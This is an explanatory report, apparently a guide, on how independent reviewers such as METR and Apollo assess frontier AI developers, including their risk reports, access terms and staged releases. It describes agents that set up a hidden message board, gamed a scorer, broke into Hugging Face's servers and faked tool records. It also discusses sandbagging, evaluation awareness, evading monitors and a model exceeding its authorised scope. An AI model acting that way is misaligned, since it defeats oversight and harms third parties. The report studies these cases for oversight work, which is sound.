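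| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Approval before publication | None | None over the full text, but staff remarks need an attestation or independent proof |
| Right to contest a redaction | METR can question it in public without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

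### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics of the November agreements mostly compared them with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx called the scopes very narrow and noted that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. She argued that an "employee" who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would not be much like one. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise an overstatement that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors but came to the same conclusion about the promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's promise.

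OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

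The critics are right about the pledge, since "some of the same internal resources" is less than an employee has, but the narrower access may not make the work worse. Six people couldn't read everything even if they had access to it, and a team that can choose its own tests for one large training run may learn a great deal about that run. The larger weakness is that OpenAI agreed the subjects in advance, so all four assessors could miss a serious problem elsewhere in the company. The rule about employees who approach Apollo makes this worse, because someone who wants to report such a problem would have to accept that OpenAI would hear of the approach before any real conversation took place.

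### How to tell what a published review leaves out

The terms on which the reviewer worked are among the most useful information in a review. Readers should look for answers to these questions.

- What did the reviewer ask for and not get? A list of what it received is much less informative without this. In a statement that NDTV carried, METR said that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.
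- When did the evidence arrive? If important records came on the last day, as in the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewer may have had little time to follow them up.
- Did the reviewer see the full text before the developer cut it? For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) did, and it judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, starting with their scope.
- Could the reviewer mention redactions and object to them? If not, a review with no visible gaps may still have lost important material, as readers of the summary from the OpenAI pilot had no means of knowing.
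- Is there a longer private version, and who has it?
- Which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see? METR tried to mark these in its Opus 4.6 review. In its 2025 sabotage review, METR (2025) also listed the public evidence under its own heading, so readers could see which material they could check themselves.
- Did the developer refuse to attest to anything that staff had said?
- What did the reviewer change after the developer commented on the draft?
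- If the developer claims to have fixed a problem, has anyone outside the company checked?

A redaction's length is a poor guide to its importance. Cutting ten pages of code can do less damage to the argument than cutting one number on which the conclusion depends. If the exact number is sensitive, the reviewer can often publish a range instead. Suppose a monitor missed 34 of 120 test attacks, and the developer objects to publishing either figure. The reviewer could still report that the monitor missed between a quarter and a third of the attacks. A competitor would learn little from that range, but readers could still judge whether the monitor was good enough.

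## Testing the developer's case for deployment

Once access is agreed, the reviewer can start on the developer's argument, which is usually a long document with a short conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its report, the company raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low". A reviewer could agree with almost every page and still not know whether those ratings follow from the evidence. Reviewers get further by starting from the conclusion and asking what must be true for it to hold.

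### From a conclusion to claims

The reviewer first states the conclusion specifically enough that it could be proved wrong. "Our staff can use this version, with this monitoring, at very low risk of catastrophic sabotage" is much easier to test than "The model is safe", because it names the version, the users, the safeguard and the danger. The reviewer then splits the conclusion into claims, lists the evidence for each, looks for evidence against each, and states how much confidence remains.

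Anthropic did much of the splitting itself in its summer 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By sabotage it meant autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. As METR sets out the argument, three general claims about Opus 4 supported the conclusion that this risk was very low:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
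- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then considered nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. These included planting flaws in code to help a later model, poisoning a later model's training data, and distorting decisions inside a major government. For each, the company named the factors that made it less likely and estimated their strength.

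How the claims combine matters as much as whether each is true. Anthropic's three claims back each other up, since a model would roughly have to be capable, secretive and badly motivated to cause a catastrophe this way. If a reviewer gives each claim a 10% chance of being false and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are false is 0.1%. But a single fault in the tests could mislead the company about all three. If finding one claim false raises the chance for each of the others to 50%, the combined figure is 2.5%, 25 times as high.

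Some arguments for deployment hold only if every claim in them is true. If four independent claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 66%. A reviewer who assesses each claim separately, without considering how they fit together, can miss this drop in probability.

Looking for evidence against a claim takes the most effort, because the developer chose the evidence in its report. For each claim, the reviewer can consider what the company's records would contain if the claim were false, and then request those records. The reviewer can also test the claim directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. The company's description of its monitors would probably not have revealed these weaknesses.

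### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, METR published its review of that year's sabotage case. It graded the main claims on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR called a problem critical only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Readers can therefore tell whether METR found fault only with the argument or also disagreed with the conclusion.

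Besides the published tests, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment assessments, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold for autonomy. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy and how far training might have affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. It also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. A bad answer to any of these questions would have weakened Anthropic's case for deployment.

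METR agreed that the risk was low and accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways. It mostly, but not fully, agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives "instinctually", without writing out a readable plan, and that the report's tests might not make this obvious. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. That reason would be weaker for a more capable model, even if it behaved identically in tests.

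METR also rejected some of the evidence for claims it accepted. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's susceptibility to certain kinds of manipulation suggested a limit on how complex a plan it could carry out. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to mislead and still be good at difficult work. It suggested that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion if they proved wrong.

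An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic addressed many of these before publication, so the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new. The public therefore got a better argument but learned less about the one that had originally convinced the company.

METR handled this better in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This time it could draw on more of its own evidence, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. It found that the company generally presented its evidence clearly. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that METR again judged the sabotage risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested had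 weakened the alignment assessments.

The review that METR published in May was less favourable. Anthropic had claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review rather than the updated one, because the original covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it.

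A claim that risk is "very low" should count for little more than the company's opinion if it lacks adequate support, because anyone deciding whether to widen access to a model needs a reason to believe it. METR's finding in May doesn't show that the risk was high, since a company can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

### When the reviewer builds the case

All three reviews started from an argument Anthropic had written, but for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR chose the question and built the argument itself. It asked whether AI agents inside four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about those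 models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the companies' safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust and would struggle to keep it going against a serious effort to stop it.

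METR said that voluntary participation constrained its work. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also needed good relations with the companies to continue its work. It admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

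The term allowing a quiet exit is the most troubling. If the company with the weakest safeguards had left, the published evidence would have looked better and readers would not have known why. Nothing suggests that this happened, and METR stood by its conclusions. But the report is better evidence of what could go wrong in the industry than of whether a particular company should deploy its model. A reviewer judging a specific deployment needs an agreement that makes any withdrawal public.

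### A worked case: the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the best recent example of how much a reviewer can learn inside a company and how little of it may reach the public. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress soon. The answers affect deployment because a company whose models help build their successors may develop models with dangerous abilities before it has safeguards for them.

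Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces a longer list of the material they examined, including measures of algorithmic efficiency, records of AI's contributions to research, and the company's own analyses.

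Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed the two knew more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company. Their help surely saved weeks, but also gave Anthropic staff some influence over which data METR saw and how METR interpreted them. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

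METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR based this judgement on all the evidence, including some that readers couldn't see. The main public evidence was an estimate of 1.9 times from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

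The 95% confidence interval on that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any speed-up to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

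METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. But METR was very unsure of AI's share, and thought other causes had probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

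Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave little weight to the 12-fold gain employees reported, because they had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. As a hypothetical example, if AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes 54% of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

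Surveys of this kind had drawn criticism before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what Anthropic's survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. It also suggested that Anthropic publish what the company and its senior staff believed about the speed-up, and leave out such surveys if the company thought they were not very informative.

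METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would slow Anthropic within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times as new information arrived. It said its main estimate could be too high because the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

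### What Anthropic removed, and how it replied

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms let METR disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning where it relies on that evidence. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

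Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic on the day of publication. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions and promised a company analysis in the coming weeks, including how Anthropic measured up to its own policy. McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who make the company's final determinations on risk.

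He defends the redactions by arguing that the details would help rivals go faster, but that is a better reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up than its size. Anthropic could have let a second reviewer with no ties to METR examine the full report and publish only whether it agreed with the estimate, which would have revealed almost nothing to competitors.

### The dispute over the threshold

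Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Zinner sets out two further conditions. The company must compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. The trend must also seem likely to produce even more acceleration if it continues.

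In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic accepted that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

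METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was therefore literally true of its estimate but gave readers too firm an impression. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

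METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying in November that, by her reading, the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing as a reader of her colleagues' assessment. Her view is compatible with the researchers' earlier view because she was judging later evidence, from a period in which Anthropic had finished training more capable internal models.

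Zinner compares a series of filings for Anthropic's stock market launch in which the company changed its public position. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its 10 November filing, it declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

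A threshold that counts expectations makes sense, because a benchmark trend appears only after the research behind it is finished. But the decisive evidence then becomes private forecasts, which outsiders can check much less easily than past scores. Forecasts are also among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating. The filing doesn't name the future models, specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or give a date.

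It is hard to say how much METR's review influenced the determination. Anthropic made the determination public five days after METR published its review, but had already warned investors that the determination was close. METR had also been working with Anthropic's researchers since August, so it may have influenced them long before either document appeared.

The policy sets out plans for a company past this threshold to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next large training run to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and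 security work, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said no safety incident had caused it. These are larger steps than a critical review usually produces, but Anthropic took them by choice, and METR had no power to require any.

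### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It most weakens claims about a model's goals, because a model with the goal of misleading its developers would have a strong reason to behave well while they were watching. It can also happen without any plan to deceive, if training has rewarded particular behaviour in situations that look like tests.

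Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Over 500 tests, it would misbehave once on average, compared with ten times if it treated tests like real work. A reviewer who saw one failure in 500 might well call it an accident, and running another 500 of the same tests would not correct the underestimate.

The model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it suspects nothing. METR doubted that Anthropic's evidence about hidden reasoning on complex tasks extended to simple thoughts, such as noticing an evaluation, which a model may not need to write down. Reviewers should therefore compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday work inside the company. If it misbehaves more often in everyday work, reviewers can't rely on the rate measured in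 tests. Matching rates offer some reassurance, but the company's monitors may have missed the same misbehaviour that the tests missed.

### Scores that are too low

A model may also score poorly because testers did too little elicitation, the work of drawing out its full ability. Elicitation can include better instructions, more tools, more attempts and further training, all of which take time or money. Anthropic's tests suggested that Opus 4 often made clear mistakes on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of work. METR thought the model could plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive setup, such as running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. METR did not think this made sabotage much more likely, because the setup was so impractical and serious sabotage would require reliability on far longer tasks.

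Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that it had trained Opus 4 heavily for reliability, which would make sandbagging difficult. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't described the training in enough detail to show this. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, a model could still sandbag on long ones. Anthropic also thought a misaligned model would gain little by appearing weak, because staff would then give it less to do. METR disagreed because a model could hide its abilities and wait for a better chance.

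A reviewer should treat a low score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and ask how hard the testers tried. If the developer argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do a dangerous task, the tests should show that it falls short by a margin. If the model fails on a budget of $50 per attempt, the developer has not shown that it would also fail at $5,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford.

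### Evidence that only the developer has

Some claims depend on facts that no outside test can supply, such as what the company trained the model on or how often a monitor failed last month. For its 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of questions about the assumptions METR expected to matter most. Anthropic answered them, and METR followed up on several answers in writing and in calls. METR published the questions but could not publish the replies. This method puts the company on record, so misleading the reviewer would require a deliberate lie, but it can't catch a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed.

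A developer can be mistaken about its own safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, and it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a reviewer had asked about the classifiers during those months, Anthropic would presumably have said in good faith that they were working, and only a check of the running system could have revealed the problem.

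Reviewers can reduce their dependence on the developer by choosing samples themselves. If a developer offers 200 transcripts, the reviewer could ask for every transcript from three randomly chosen days and compare the number received with the usage totals for those days. This would expose careless omissions and make deliberate ones harder. A developer could still defeat the check by falsifying both the transcripts and the totals.

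### How much a review can support

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on the shortage of specialised evaluators, also proposes a scale for the strength of a review. Its four AI Assurance Levels start at AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period. Verification gets stronger at each level up to AAL-4, where auditors check the company's claims continuously, using methods that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive them. The scale measures how far readers can rely on a finding, whether the finding is alarming or comforting.

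METR's 2025 sabotage review belongs near the bottom of this scale. It covered two models and relied on the company's good faith, and METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. The November assessment involved much deeper access, but it ended after eleven weeks and depended on data that Anthropic's staff collected. It was far below AAL-4, and METR did not claim that it reached that level.

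The required level should depend on how the developer plans to use the finding. AAL-1 may be enough for a slightly improved model that the developer can withdraw within hours. If the developer plans to publish the weights of a much more capable model, a reviewer that cannot verify the training records should say that its evidence is too weak to support the release, even if every test result looks good.

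## Releasing in stages, with a review before each

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and makes a new decision before each. A reviewer whose evidence is too weak to support a general release may still be able to support a smaller one, because fifty vetted companies can do less harm with a model than fifty million unvetted users. The companies' experience can also help the reviewer judge the next step. Staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop at any step and each step produces evidence that bears on the next.

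OpenAI set the pattern with the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It published only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. Each stage made a larger model public rather than giving more people access to the same one. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could not have withdrawn a version after releasing it, though it could have held back the larger ones.

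Some people doubt that such caution is sincere. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users brought up GPT-2 and debated whether the warnings were marketing. Written conditions for entering each stage partly address this doubt, because outsiders can then compare what the developer said it would find out at that stage with what it actually found out.

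### The stages and their entry conditions

The table lists workable conditions for five stages. Each row depends on the evidence from earlier stages still applying to the current version of the model.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What it can teach | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Tests for sabotage and unauthorised actions, monitors that cover every run, and a failed attempt by skilled people to break out of the test environment | How the model behaves over days of real work | Partly. It can switch the model off, but the code and training data the model produced remain |
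| Selected testers | Dangerous-capability tests, secure accounts, and a list of known faults | Abilities and weaknesses that staff missed | Mostly. Testers keep what they learned |
| Limited customers | Identity checks, safeguards tested for these users and their tools, and a measured detection rate for the monitors | Everyday failures, and how often filters block legitimate work | Mostly, at a cost to customers who rely on the model |
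| General access | Filters that hold up against determined attackers, a limit on the rate of serious events, and staff who can respond at any hour | Rare failures and organised misuse | Partly. It can end access but cannot recall harmful answers |
| Published weights | A case for release that holds with every safeguard removed and after hostile retraining | What outsiders can build, find and repair | No |

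Tests in a simulated AI company can provide evidence for the internal stage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the role of research assistant in such a company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, since finding no sabotage is weaker evidence if they can.

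Evidence from hosted stages is of limited use in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, so a year of good results from those filters is irrelevant. The developer also loses its monitoring, so it may never learn of harm the model causes. Evidence about the model's underlying abilities still applies. A reviewer should therefore insist on a test that retrains the model for harmful use, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, for any model whose weights a developer plans to release.

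### The break-in at Hugging Face

Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, and possibly never release them. If outsiders review models only before public launch, they will never review one that a company keeps to itself. Such a model drove the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and it intended most of the agents running on them to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for others on Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. The note was the first entry on an improvised message board. Two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled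 a server outage in early July did not know the board existed. They closed one security hole and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and cybersecurity testing resumed.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had rebuilt the message board and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alerts picked up unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. The agents gained nothing from the break-in because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were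 trying to defeat.

OpenAI automatically monitored its models' reasoning in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably a little generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software, protections that customers had but the company's own riskiest experiments did not.

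### What the outside investigation covered

OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist, who published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

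The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The report is a good account of what happened, but someone deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume would need answers to the questions it left out.

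The evidence had limits too. The investigators could not run the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked tool records in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently in small experiments. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the new details.

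METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists the access it thinks investigators need, including the ability to run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also sees value in narrower early investigations, which can establish basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI fits this description, and a developer shouldn't treat such an investigation as clearance to continue.

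### Where the internal hold point belongs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's timeline supports it. The main model was never going to be released, so it would not have had a pre-release test. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but agents running on that model still joined the attack about two weeks later.

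An embedded evaluator might also have missed the danger. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May, but nobody with the power to stop the work understood them. More observers would have improved the odds of recognizing the danger, but the company also needed a rule that required someone to stop the runs until they could explain the signs.

The first hold point should come before the developer first gives a substantially more capable model tools and any route to a network, with another before wider staff use. A hold just before employees start using a model would have come too late, since these agents were still in training and testing. As a practical trigger, the UK's AISI suggests testing whenever a model beats the previous best on general capability benchmarks, even during training.

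OpenAI has adopted something close to an entry condition for this stage. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires that the model's reasoning be monitored in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For models in its Astra class, the requirement extends to every use with tools. OpenAI checks its own compliance, but an outside reviewer could check it by comparing a complete list of runs with the list of monitored ones. The reviewer would also have to attack the monitor to look for weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

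In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research expects that outside reviews of training won't slow releases, because reviewers can work while training continues. A hold on training would still slow them. After the incident, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones, and it described the cost and delay as significant. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo look for subversion during internal deployment, one of the four subjects in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The published terms don't let Apollo stop anything.

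### Who decided in four releases

Evidence that outside review works has to come from cases in which an outsider's finding changed what the developer did. A developer that holds back a model shows only that it can restrain itself. The evidence from four decisions in 2026 is mixed.

In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", according to the model's system card. A limited set of partners could use the model for defensive cybersecurity under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page card was the first Anthropic had published without selling the model. The decision to restrict access was the company's own judgement. The card has a section on external testing, but Anthropic does not present the restriction as a response to an outside finding.

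**Claude Fable 5.** Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the Department of Commerce as the source of the order. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

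The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

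Anthropic considers the flaw minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also says that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but the comparison with other models is the right test. If weaker models could do the same work, the suspension did little to hinder attackers while depriving customers of a useful product.

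**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI began releasing Astra in September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Outside groups, including SecureBio, which specializes in biology, had tested the model, but OpenAI attributed the limits to its own classification.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of the next version. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI again made the decision itself, using its own evidence. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A reviewer of that release would want to see how the new model performed on the tests that the earlier version failed.

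| Decision | Who made it | Evidence behind it | Did an outsider's finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The company's assessment of the model's capabilities | No public sign of it |
| Suspend Fable 5 | Commerce Department, with Anthropic extending it to all users | Amazon researchers' report | Yes |
| Limit Astra's cyber features | OpenAI | The company's own risk classification | No public sign of it |
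| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal tests | No public sign of it |

The one clear case of outside influence came after the release, from researchers at another company and a government that could give orders, not from an appointed reviewer. Public criticism also changed Fable 5 in its first days. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed undisclosed limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits are a particular problem in a staged release because a tester may measure a weakened model and mistake the result for its full ability.

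In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. Before these four decisions, reviewers may well have prompted changes that the companies never described. A developer could make this clear by publishing a short note with each release, listing what outside reviewers found and what it changed as a result.

### What a quiet stage proves

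If a developer gives a model to a limited group and nothing serious goes wrong in 10,000 uses, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious events is below about 3 in 10,000, assuming the uses are independent. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is *p* per use, the chance of seeing no serious events in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

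General access might bring 10 million uses, and a rate of 3 in 10,000 would then mean 3,000 serious events. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every event. If its monitors detect only half, the limit of 3/*n* applies only to detected events, and the limit for all events is twice as high. The trial would then have ruled out only rates above 6 in 10,000, or 6,000 events in 10 million uses.

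SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of showing no such events, while ten million runs would produce about 213. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed until someone told them, so a developer can't count on victims to report what its monitors miss.

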